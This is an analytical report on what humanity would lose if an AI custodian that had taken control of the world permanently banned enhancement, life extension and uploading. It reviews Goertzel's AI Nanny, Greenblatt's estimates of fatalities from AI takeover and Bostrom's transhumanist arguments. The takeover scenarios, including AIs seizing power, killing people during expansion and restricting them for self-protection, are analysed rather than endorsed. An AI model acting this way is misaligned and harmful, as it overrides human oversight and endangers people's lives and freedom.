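# What would be lost if an AI kept humanity biologically unmodified: enhancement, life extension and uploading

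## What does it mean for an AI to keep humanity biologically unmodified?

An AI that took control of the world might keep people healthy, comfortable and safe, but permanently refuse to let them enhance their minds, stop ageing or move into computers. In this report, "custodian AI" means such a system and "the ban" means its refusal. Thinkers disagree about how much value the ban would destroy. Some see a catastrophe almost as bad as extinction, others a small loss, and a few a gain.

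A girl is born fifty years after the ban began. Doctors vaccinate her, set her broken arm and cure any cancer she gets. She never goes hungry and never lives through a war. She can study, fall in love, raise children, write novels and see the world. She cannot take a drug that would give her a better memory than any human has ever had, and her parents could not choose genes for her that would do the same. From middle age her body declines much as bodies do now, perhaps with less pain, and she dies at about the age the healthiest people reach today. She cannot have her brain copied into a computer before she dies. The same limits apply to everyone she meets and to all her descendants.

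An enhancement is a biological or technical change that raises a capacity above the normal human range, whereas a treatment returns a sick person to that range. The distinction is less clear for ageing, because curing every disease of old age would achieve much of what curing ageing itself would. Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation to improve people's moral motives. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means copying the working structure of a particular brain into a computer that then runs the same mind. A posthuman is a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and that doing so could be very good. Bioconservatives think that using technology to alter human nature threatens important goods, and that societies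 should restrain it.

People also disagree about what makes an outcome good. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so the vast number of people who might live later matters enormously. On the person-affecting view, only the well-being of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters, and creating extra happy people adds nothing. An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of humanity or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. Whether the ban counts as the second kind depends on how much of that potential requires the things it forbids.

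### Where the scenario comes from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed the nearest thing to a design for a custodian. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that governments move too slowly to keep up, and that nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. He proposed a more modest machine, about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would delay the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence by so much that people can no longer foresee what follows, while humanity worked out what sort of singularity it wanted.

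The Nanny's built-in goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its other goals, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose. It would also help to abolish disease and involuntary death. It would therefore impose only part of the ban, since it would work to end death from old age and would block enhancement or uploading only where they threatened its other goals.

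Goertzel wanted the arrangement to end, and one of his premises was that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. But he suggested that people might launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more years if the hard problems were still unsolved after the first 200. He replied only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after the launch, too late to undo it. A few months later, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he considered a permanent Nanny. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity arrives in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or AIs choose not to pursue one. Goertzel described one way this could happen, in which people build a Nanny either to delay the singularity or to prevent it forever.

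According to *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, the AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that a safe Nanny would be easier to build than the fully friendly AI it was meant to postpone, because they thought it would require solving most or all of the same problems. Goertzel thought the Nanny would be easier, because a machine that leaves its own goals and intelligence alone avoids the hardest problem, which is keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, anyone able to build a safe Nanny could have built an AI that didn't need to ban anything, and a permanent Nanny would more likely come about by mistake.

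*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, several of which involve an AI custodian. The "gatekeeper" interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from creating another superintelligence. Technological progress stalls for good, yet human-machine cyborgs exist, so people have already modified themselves to some degree. The "protector god" maximises human happiness, but only by means that leave people feeling in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The "zookeeper" keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. None of these is quite the ban on biological modification, though the gatekeeper's restriction is also permanent and the protector god is also kind.

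### Would anyone survive to be kept?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered what would happen if AIs seized power against the wishes of the people who made them. He guessed that about 50% of people now living would die in expectation, and that humanity would have about a 25% chance of going extinct.

Greenblatt argued that an AI with no motive to spare people would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. Sparing them would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a very faint motive could be enough, whether the AI cared slightly about people itself or other powerful beings offered it something in return for keeping them alive. He put the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, from an active wish to kill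 or transform people at 4%, and from the violence of the takeover itself at 5%. In the remaining three-quarters of cases he expected about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to roughly half of all people.

Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and in the discussion below them he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to perhaps 35%. One commenter disputed that an AI would keep people alive just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe is still a whole galaxy, the commenter argued, and an AI deciding how best to use each galaxy might never choose to use one for people. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would set aside a small share of its resources for people however much it had,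 but nobody knows which kind an AI would have.

The 75% chance of survivors is different from the chance of the ban. Greenblatt did not count consensual uploading as death, or people freely turning themselves into something very inhuman as extinction, so the worlds where he counts survivors include some where people do what the ban forbids. But his definition of a takeover would exclude a Nanny that governments installed on purpose and that did what they intended.

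### Forbidding, withholding and rationing

An AI custodian that forbids enhancement, life extension and uploading stops people from developing them even when they could do so without its help. It closes the laboratories or prevents them from opening. People lose these technologies permanently, however ingenious they are.

A custodian that only withholds its help lets human scientists continue their own research. It may know how to stop ageing, or be able to find out in an afternoon, but it doesn't tell them, so they work at human speed. If they take three hundred years to find a cure, people will die throughout that time whom the custodian could have saved. That is terrible for those people, but later generations still get the cure. Withholding help becomes harder to distinguish from blocking research if the custodian also controls the computers, energy and raw materials, because researchers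 can then do little without its cooperation.

A custodian AI could also allow any medical intervention and limit only how much matter humanity gets. The LessWrong post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents this as a likely result of the current course of AI development. In its scenario, humanity gets a tiny share of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, and life there can be as good as those resources allow. People might live for ages, upload themselves or become something else, and what the post calls "the future of humanity" need not include any biological humans. But a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so nobody living on that share could grow to match the strongest AIs, and in the very distant future its resources would run out sooner than a larger share's would.

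Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, argued that leaving humanity only the Solar System meets the standard definition of an existential risk, even if many people would not call it doom. By that definition, an existential catastrophe could happen even in a world where no one ages. A custodian could also forbid every enhancement and still let ordinary humans settle a million planets. On the total view these are very different losses, so it matters which one an AI imposes. The word "ban" properly applies only to a custodian that forbids enhancement.

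### An unlikely middle case

An AI custodian that keeps humanity biologically unmodified would care enough about people to feed them and cure their cancers, but would still let every one of them die of old age. It is hard to see why an AI would do both. If it didn't care about people, it would let humanity perish, and if it did, it would give them what they want, which for a great many includes going on living. The custodian's motives would have to fall somewhere between the two.

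One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called even that milder outcome a fragile equilibrium, because people would go extinct if the AI valued them slightly less and get a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. Another, in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, thought that preserving humans exactly as they are was a narrow target even for a slightly nice AI. The blog post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes a similar claim about a future in which human oligarchs capture everything, calling it "a tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless plenty. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also maintains that a superintelligence has to economise only on matter and computing power. If so, a cure for ageing would use almost none of its resources, and the need to save them could not explain why it withheld one.

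An AI might keep humanity biologically unmodified to protect itself. The philosopher Adam Bales observed in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that an AI guarding its power might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. These could plausibly include uploads that can copy themselves and ways to greatly raise human intelligence, but not a treatment that gives an eighty-year-old the arteries of a twenty-year-old, so self-protection explains a ban on enhancement and uploading much better than a ban on curing ageing. Bales also noted that an AI far enough ahead of humans would have little to fear from them. The motive therefore makes sense only if the AI is not that far ahead, or if enhancement would let people catch up.

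Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that kindness varies in more than amount. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list ways an AI could care about people and still get it wrong. It might govern for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, or keep a humanity that it has edited to its taste, as people who love nature might still edit out the parasites. A ban on self-modification would fit that list. An AI that learned to value humans from human writing might value them as the writing portrays them, growing old and dying. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict any of this, and they think that even a terrarium of happy humans is unlikely.

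People might also build the ban into the AI deliberately. Goertzel's eternal Nanny would be a deliberate creation, and bioconservatives have their own reasons to want something like it. This is the most plausible route to a full ban, because it only requires builders who wanted the ban or neglected to give it an end date, rather than an odd coincidence in the AI's motives. Even so, a full ban is probably not the most likely form of custody. A custodian that bars uploading but lets people cure ageing is more plausible than one that bars both, which is a good reason to assess the loss from banning each technology separately.

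### Compared with what?

A reader commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* pictured humans as housecats, mostly cared for among much more powerful creatures, and called this an "okayish" future. Yudkowsky and Soares called humanity's confinement to a terrarium a tragedy on a cosmic scale. They may not disagree about very much, since the commenter was comparing such a life with going extinct like the dodo, while Yudkowsky and Soares were comparing it with a future in which humanity reaches the stars.

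The ban looks good on most views when compared with extinction. People alive now keep their lives, which is what matters on the person-affecting view, and billions of decent lives follow, which the total view also counts. The ban can also be compared with the open future, in which humans survive and are free to use these technologies but don't have to. Goertzel, who hoped that some copies of himself would ascend to "godhood", also wanted anyone who preferred to remain a "legacy human" to be able to. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The ban is an enforced plateau, while whether the open future leads to posthumanity depends on what people choose.

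The open future includes survival by definition, so comparing the ban with it leaves out the danger that led Goertzel to propose a Nanny. Suppose the real alternative to a custodian is a gamble, with probability *p* of reaching the open future and 1 − *p* of extinction. Let extinction have a value of zero, the ban a value of *B* and the open future a value of *O*. The gamble has the higher expected value when *pO* > *B*, or *p* > *B*/*O*. Someone who thinks the ban preserves nine-tenths of the open future's value should refuse the gamble unless survival is more than 90% likely, while someone who thinks it preserves a millionth should accept almost any odds.

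## Why do transhumanists think the best lives lie beyond human biology?

One reason the open future might be worth far more than a future under the ban is that far more people might live in it. Transhumanists add that each of those lives could be much better than any human life so far. Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed case for this, and most critics respond to him.

### The space of possible lives

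In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), Bostrom compared humans to chimpanzees, which lack the brains to understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship. Humans are animals too, and he saw no reason to think their own biology is any less limiting. He inferred that the thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are probably a tiny part of what physics allows. Some of the rest may be extremely valuable, and humans may find it as hard to imagine as a chimpanzee would find philosophy.

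The limits Bostrom had in mind are practical. People lack the brainpower to picture a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read and remember every book in the Library of Congress, though neither feat is logically impossible. Short lives are another limit. Bostrom granted that Beethoven and Goethe might have turned into "rigid old grumps" had they lived until now, but with lasting health they might also have reached a maturity that people today can barely imagine. Since nobody can rule that out, he concluded that there is "at least a serious possibility" of something very precious beyond the human range, and that this is a reason to explore.

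Bostrom later added a parable in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). A tribe has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports seeing plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon. Nobody has explored this land, but the tribe can reasonably suppose that so large a territory holds great riches. Bostrom argued that, similarly, far more ways of living are open to beings with posthuman capacities than to those with human capacities, so it would be odd if all the best ways of living were already open to humans.

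The size of the space of possible lives is an uncertain guide to their value, though. Most possible buildings would fall down, and a larger space of possible lives also contains more terrible ones. Human tastes and abilities evolved together, so humans may already live in an unusually good region of that space for creatures like them. Bostrom claimed only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and he accepted that others would be wretched. Even if the best life lies outside the human range, the parable can't be used to estimate whether it is 1% better than the best human life or a thousand times better. The parable is still a reason to take seriously the possibility that the open future is worth far more than the ban.

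### Goods that people may already value

Some transhumanists appeal to a cosmic purpose to explain why humans should care about posthuman goods that may be beyond human understanding. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) discusses the writer Ted Chu, who holds that human happiness is not an end in itself and that humanity ought to create vastly superior "cosmic beings". Blackford is sympathetic to enhancement, but he doubts that a purpose could bind people regardless of what they want, or that the idea even makes sense.

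Bostrom avoided the problem by borrowing a dispositional theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. As Bostrom stated it, your values are exactly those things that you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and were thinking about them as clearly as you could. Simply wanting something isn't enough, because a smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but doesn't want to want one.

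On this theory, you can value things you have never experienced. A music lover who has never heard Bach's Mass in B minor may already value it, if they would come to want it in the right way once they knew it. Likewise, your current dispositions could mean that you already value some posthuman experiences, although you lack the senses or the intelligence to have them. Bostrom concluded that transhumanists need not ask anyone to give up human values or to prefer posthumans to humans. If he is right, people living under the ban could be perfectly content and still lack things that are valuable by their own standards.

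The theory allows for such values but doesn't show that any exist. Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* takes up an objection from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Posthumans with a keener sense of smell might enjoy the smell of dog excrement. It would be absurd to say that you therefore already value that smell, or that you should alter your children so that they can enjoy it. Agar also compared Bostrom to someone buying a house unseen.

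A defender of Bostrom can answer that most people would not want to want that pleasure, however well they understood it, so it fails Lewis's test. That answer works only if people keep their current dispositions while taking the test. Becoming perfectly acquainted with a posthuman good may require new senses and a different brain, and Bostrom gave no rule for telling when such changes replace a person's judgement rather than inform it.

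### From a little more to far more

In his 2008 paper, Bostrom relied less on the unknown and more on things people already want. He named three central capacities and argued that raising any one of them far enough with technology could make somebody posthuman. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. Somebody with an ordinary mind who stayed in perfect health for 500 years would therefore be posthuman, and might well still be human too, depending on how broadly one uses the word.

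He asked the reader to imagine the change happening gradually. At first your bad knee heals, you concentrate more easily and you hear more in the music you like. You play in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day. These changes are all within the human range, and few people would object to them. By your 170th birthday you feel stronger than ever, you have invented new art forms, and you and your friends play a game that depends on faculties no human has. The question is whether the later changes are good for the same reasons as the early ones.

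Bostrom's main evidence is that people who already have a high level of some capacity still want more of it. He thought the very old were better judges of whether life past 90 is worth having than the young, many of whom say they would not care to live that long. He cited a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% of them would not give up any time in their current state for a shorter life in excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. For cognition he had only his own impressions. Musically gifted people seem to work harder at music than people with no ear for it. Money and fame may explain part of that, so he imagined people locked in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and instruments, and guessed that the talented would still work at least as hard as the rest. Unlike extra money, extra musical ability does not seem to matter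 less to people who already have a lot of it.

He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if extra capacity were valuable up to the present human maximum and worthless beyond it. That is a good argument against a sudden stop, but it does not rule out a gradual levelling off. Suppose that the value *V* of a life depends on capacity *c* by the formula *V* = 1 − e^(−*c*). More capacity always makes the life better, but *V* never reaches 1. If the most capable humans are at *c* = 3, their lives already have a value of 0.95, and no enhancement could improve them by much more than 5%. If *V* = *c* instead, ten times the capacity makes a life ten times as good. Gifted people would want more capacity under either formula, so the fact that they want more cannot show which formula is right.

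Bostrom partly conceded this. In a footnote, he wrote that it is hard to tell whether the benefit of further gains shrinks, grows or stays constant at higher levels, although later in the paper he suggested that it appears to grow for many cognitive faculties. In another footnote, he admitted that talented people may have become talented because they cared so much, in which case their enthusiasm is weak evidence about the value of talent. He called the argument defeasible, meaning that further facts or better reasoning could overturn it. The argument makes it fairly likely that going somewhat beyond the human maximum would be good for people, but gives much less reason to think that going far beyond it would be far better.

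The transhumanist case is weakest for emotion, because it is hard to say what would count as an emotional improvement in a healthy person. Bostrom compared present humans to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, but he did not insist that posthuman levels of emotion are possible.

Agar thinks the benefits of enhancement eventually decline. He accepts moderate enhancement, up to or near the best that humans can now manage, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far past it. According to Blackford, Agar worries that radical enhancement would promote some human values at the expense of others, such as attachment to the people and causes one loves now. Bostrom considered a similar worry, that posthumans would lose interest in human culture. He replied that listeners who have learned to enjoy Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans who found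 the old challenges too easy could find harder ones. Blackford doubted that all humans value staying human, since many chafe at their limits. The disagreement is more about how much people would lose without enhancement than whether they would lose anything. Even by Agar's standards, people would lose something if a ban stopped them from going slightly past the present human limit.

### Can anyone know that posthuman lives would be better?

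Vaccari thinks that nobody has shown posthuman life to be better, and that nobody can. A posthuman world would result from countless separate decisions by people with different values, so he thinks its benefits are impossible to calculate. He argues that something unknown cannot be a reason for anything. He also denies that greater capacities reliably make lives better. Parents might give their child a genius for mathematics, and the child might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and his co-authors, Cynthia's great empathy would have made her a fine social worker, but she uses it to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable retired people.

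Bostrom had already allowed for cases like Cynthia's. He said that posthuman capacities are good in the way that health and money are good. They normally make a life go better, although someone may be murdered for their money. An unknown can also be a reason to explore, even if it is a poor reason to move everyone at once. It would be sensible for the tribe in the valley to send scouts, though foolish to abandon its village because of the sage's report.

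Vaccari's doubts about prediction are more damaging to claims about how much the ban would destroy. Bostrom claimed that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people *could* benefit from becoming posthuman. He deliberately set aside cost, risk and the effects on society, and he assumed a society suited to posthumans. To call the ban a catastrophe, one must also think that free people would find the good posthuman lives more often than the bad ones, which Bostrom's two essays do not establish.

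But Vaccari did not defend a ban. He thought that dread of an appalling posthuman future was as badly founded as hope for a wonderful one, and he wanted people to judge each enhancement on its merits, which a custodian enforcing a permanent ban would prevent. Some of his other complaints matter less here. He objected that transhumanists put future technology ahead of children who are dying now of hunger and preventable disease, but a custodian that feeds and cures everyone would already have solved those problems. He also noted that transhumanist ideas have had a cool reception in Japan and little influence in Latin America. Fewer people may well use the technologies as a result, but in the open future anyone who doesn't want them can decline.

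Other critics think the promised life is incoherent. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, quoted Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, in which a posthuman addresses present-day humans, as evidence that transhumanists want to "have it all". The posthuman says that if the best moment of a human life were the top of a mountain eight kilometres high, its own home would be a million light-years up. In that world suffering belongs to the past, and a melting snowman counts as a tragedy. Porter argued that some goods, such as beauty and equality, cannot be maximised together. He took this example from a Ted Chiang short story about a technology that makes people unable to see whether a face is attractive. If everybody were equally beautiful, he argued, nobody would stand out, and beauty may depend on somebody standing out.

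Porter also summarised an article by Susan B. Levin, who later wrote the critical book *Posthuman Bliss?*. Levin argued that aspiration depends on contrast, because you can only aspire to something you see you lack. Transhumanists who promise to remove every lack may therefore be promising to remove aspiration too. Levin pointed out that even the letter-writer's life still contains contrast, since the snowman counts as a tragedy.

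These objections weaken the *Letter* more than they weaken the argument in the two essays. The 170-year-old in Bostrom's story still sympathises with people who suffer misfortunes and thinks things are getting better, so she has plenty to aspire to. Bostrom also suggested that in differently built minds, greater and lesser pleasures might play the role that pleasure and pain play now. Beauty and equality conflict for humans too. To have better lives, posthumans would only have to balance such goods better than humans can, not maximise all of them at once.

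Porter raised another objection, which he called the "value(s) problem". People in different communities and periods disagree about what counts as health or enhancement, and new technology can change their views. He used the philosopher Ciano Aydin's example of a brain implant for storing information. People with the implant might come to think of memory as storage and retrieval, and then judge every improvement by speed and volume. They would be pleased with the result partly because the implant had changed what they meant by a good memory.

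### Choosing a change that alters your standards

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes the standards by which you judge it. Blackford explained that such experiences make it hard to choose rationally, because your preferences before and after may disagree and it isn't clear which should count. Agar uses the same problem to argue against radical enhancement. Even if becoming posthuman were a mistake by all the values a person holds today, they might be delighted with it afterwards, so their delight would not show that they had chosen well. The problem also weakens Bostrom's appeal to gifted people as the best judges of their gifts, since having a gift may have shaped what they value.

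Blackford replied that people often make transformative choices, such as having children, joining the army or training as doctors, knowing that their priorities will change. Most children want to grow up, so people's present values already include some willingness to let those values change. He thought radical enhancement was different because nobody has done it yet, whereas medical students have met doctors. The first posthuman would be more like a young traveller who goes abroad to "find herself", but would face greater risks. He recommended approaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, pausing along the way to reassess.

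One weakness of gradual change is that people would assess each step by standards that the previous one had already altered. They might therefore approve every step towards a result that nobody at the start would have accepted. Blackford was less troubled by this drift, because people who could have foreseen today's sexual morality might have prevented changes that many now welcome.

The lack of role models is a better argument for going slowly than for never starting. If enhancement were allowed, the first volunteers would live among people who could watch them, question them and decide whether to follow. With no volunteers to learn from under the ban, people would know no more about posthuman life after ten thousand years than they do now.

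### Would the posthuman still be you?

In an example of Bostrom's, an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs turns into the composer Joseph Haydn. It might be good to be Haydn, but turning into him might not be good for Bloggs. He would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and he might no longer exist to enjoy the better life. If becoming posthuman were like that, posthuman lives could be wonderful and still not benefit anyone alive today.

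Bostrom thought enhancement need not destroy a person's identity, because adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them does. Brain damage can destroy a person in a way that education doesn't, however much education changes them. He thought identity was safest when people choose each step freely, change slowly, and keep the use of their old abilities, their memories, and many of their desires and relationships. They should also be able to see the change as part of their own life story. Stopping ageing would pose little threat to identity. Bostrom wrote that if a scientist were going to switch off ageing in his cells overnight, he would worry about the operation going wrong, not about it succeeding. Uploading is a harder case, because it is disputable whether a copy of your brain would be you.

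Bostrom also compared becoming posthuman to growing up, since an adult's mind differs enormously from the infant's it came from. If identity survives that change, it should survive an equally large one later. If it doesn't, then losing identity in that sense can't be so bad, because nobody thinks it a misfortune for a child to grow up. This is a strong reply to the claim that a change must be bad for you simply because it is large. But an adult, unlike an infant, has a marriage, convictions or half-finished work to lose. He accepted that such attachments could be decisive for some people. If Mr Bloggs cared above all about honouring his wife's deepest wishes, and she wished him not to become posthuman, then becoming one might be bad for him.

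What enhancement adds can also crowd out what was there before. A person whose memories and interests grew a thousandfold might keep all the old ones but hardly ever think of them. In Bostrom's own story, while you are still within the human range, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones to discuss more serious things with. He presented this as an improvement, and perhaps it is, but it seems to conflict with his condition that you keep many of your old relationships.

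How much this matters depends on one's theory of value. On the total view, a posthuman life counts in full whether or not the person living it was ever human, and Bostrom observed that people may want future generations to be posthuman even if they could not become posthuman themselves. On the person-affecting view, the ban harms people alive today only if they could have undergone the changes it forbids and remained the same people. That is easy to believe of a cure for ageing or a better memory, but much harder to believe of a change into something as different from a human as a human is from a chimpanzee.

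## How much of humanity's potential would be lost, in numbers?

On the total view, one way to estimate the loss is to count the years of life that each future could contain. Bostrom (2013) made three such estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If ordinary humans never leave Earth, and the planet can support a billion of them at a time for another billion years, the total is 10^18 life-years (a 1 followed by 18 zeros), or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If biological humans settle all the space they can reach, the total is at least 10^34 life-years. If most future minds run on computers instead, it is at least 10^54, counting time as those minds would experience it.

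| Future | Life-years | Share of the largest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10^18 | 10^-36 |
| Biological humans throughout reachable space | 10^34 | 10^-20 |
| Emulated minds throughout reachable space | 10^54 | 1 |

In this count, keeping biological humans on Earth reduces the total by 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and barring uploading reduces it by 20. The ban does not by itself confine anyone to Earth, so a custodian AI that enforced it but let people settle other stars would preserve 10^-20 of the total, while one that also kept them on Earth would preserve 10^-36.

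Uploading matters so much because the same resources could support far more minds on computers than in bodies. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the number of galaxies humanity could affect at 20 billion, compared with 4 billion in the LessWrong post on permanent disempowerment. If humanity got only one of those galaxies but could fill it with emulated minds, it would still have about 5 × 10^43 life-years, five billion times as many as biological humans could have in all 20 billion.

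It is disputed whether uploads would be conscious, and if they wouldn't be, the extra 20 orders of magnitude disappear. But doubt alone does little to reduce the figure. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that emulated lives count should still expect 10^52 life-years from them, 10^18 times the biological total. Bostrom reasoned in the same way about existential risk. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) recounts that he gave his largest estimate a 1% chance of being right and still found that a tiny reduction in the risk was worth more than billions of lives.

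Barring a cure for ageing would barely reduce this count. If Earth can feed a billion people at a time, it will contain 10^18 life-years over a billion years, whether as 10^16 lives of a hundred years or as 10^14 lives of ten thousand. A cure would replace some years of frailty with healthy ones, but that might raise the total by a fraction, not by many orders of magnitude. The total could even fall. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if each extra year adds less to a life than the one before, many short lives are better on the total view than a few very long ones.

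Humanity would also lose very little of its potential from a temporary ban. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, but the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, put the loss at only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, the 200-year delay that Goertzel proposed for his AI Nanny would lose about one part in 25 million of what humanity could reach. The delay would, however, be longer than the lifetimes of people alive when it began.

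### How good each year would be

Counting life-years gives a dull year the same weight as a wonderful one. An estimate of total value multiplies the number of years by their average quality, which better memories, higher intelligence and richer emotions could raise. If enhancement made the average year a thousand times better, the ban would reduce total value by another three orders of magnitude, on top of the 20 from preventing uploading. For the loss in quality to match the loss in the number of years, an enhanced year would have to be 10^20 times as good as an ordinary one.

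Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best experiences could be far better than most others, so even a factor of a thousand may be less absurd than it sounds. In one preliminary survey they cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt before his epileptic seizures. If we take him literally and read "a few" as three, each of those seconds was worth about a hundred million ordinary ones.

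Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would have made the trade. They add that his brain was much like anyone else's, and that nobody knows how good the experiences of a more complex mind could be. The value of greater capacities might also level off just above the human maximum, and then enhancement would make each year of life only a few per cent better. Estimates of the loss in quality therefore range from almost nothing to many orders of magnitude, and there is not yet enough evidence to narrow that range much.

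### Is the ban an existential catastrophe?

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) divided existential catastrophes into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. In a "shriek", some kind of posthumanity arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything that people value.

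The ban is a crunch almost by definition. One of Bostrom's examples of a crunch was a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently. A custodian AI could do the same with better tools. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, though he wrote before anyone had proposed an AI Nanny.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom replaced these classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The new classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, and what happens if it does. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, so the ban's class depends on whether the custodian counts as part of humanity. If it doesn't, people never reach maturity and the ban is permanent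 stagnation. If it does, Earth's intelligent life has reached maturity but used it badly, and the ban is a flawed realisation. Either way, Bostrom thought that permanently ruling out transformative change to human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Ord took a similar view in *The Long Reflection* (2020), an excerpt from *The Precipice*. He saw serious dangers in transforming humanity, but thought that keeping it as it is forever might waste most of its potential. Elsewhere in the book, he described one kind of existential catastrophe as an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but stays locked in a terrible form with little or no value. The ban doesn't fit this description well, because the girl born fifty years after it began has a life worth living. The loss of potential is a better reason for calling the ban a catastrophe, since a world can be good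 and still achieve only a tiny part of what was possible.

Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, thinks Bostrom's definition commits anyone who wants to prevent existential catastrophes to transhumanism, because it counts any future short of technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism* answers that longtermists need not accept this definition. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, and he wants people to spend a long period of reflection working out what that potential is. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* also denies that transhumanism is an inherent part of longtermism, though it allows that some longtermists have good reasons to support it.

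This reply succeeds as a defence of longtermism, but it doesn't settle whether the ban is a catastrophe. People would lose little from the ban if they reflected for a thousand years and decided to stay as they are, but nearly everything if they decided that the best futures required posthumans.

### Good futures that miss most of the value

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that a future can be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what was achievable. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he put humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expected a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of extinction would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible value, a gain of 2% of that value. Making any surviving future as good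 as possible would add 90% of the best feasible value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%.

*No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have stopped, and nature flourishes. A generous custodian could provide much of this, but not the freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even such a world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future, because it is small or because it contains some moral mistake that its inhabitants never notice.

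One mistake on the list resembles the ban. A broadly liberal society might forbid the most valuable goods because people think them unnatural or a threat to order, much as most countries now forbid most recreational drugs. Another is a kind of inequality that the ban would prevent. In an open future, some people might live short, natural lives while others lived extraordinarily long and wonderful enhanced or digital ones. If inequality is bad in itself, that could also be a moral catastrophe.

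Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as several factors multiplied together, to show how one mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth only about 0.03. In this model, a custodian's world might score 1 on peace, health, happiness and diversity but 0.01 on people's freedom to change themselves, and it would be worth 0.01 overall. If the five goods were instead added together with equal weights, the same world would be worth about 0.8. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the goods are multiplied or added, and it is far from obvious that health and friendship lose their value when people can't enhance themselves.

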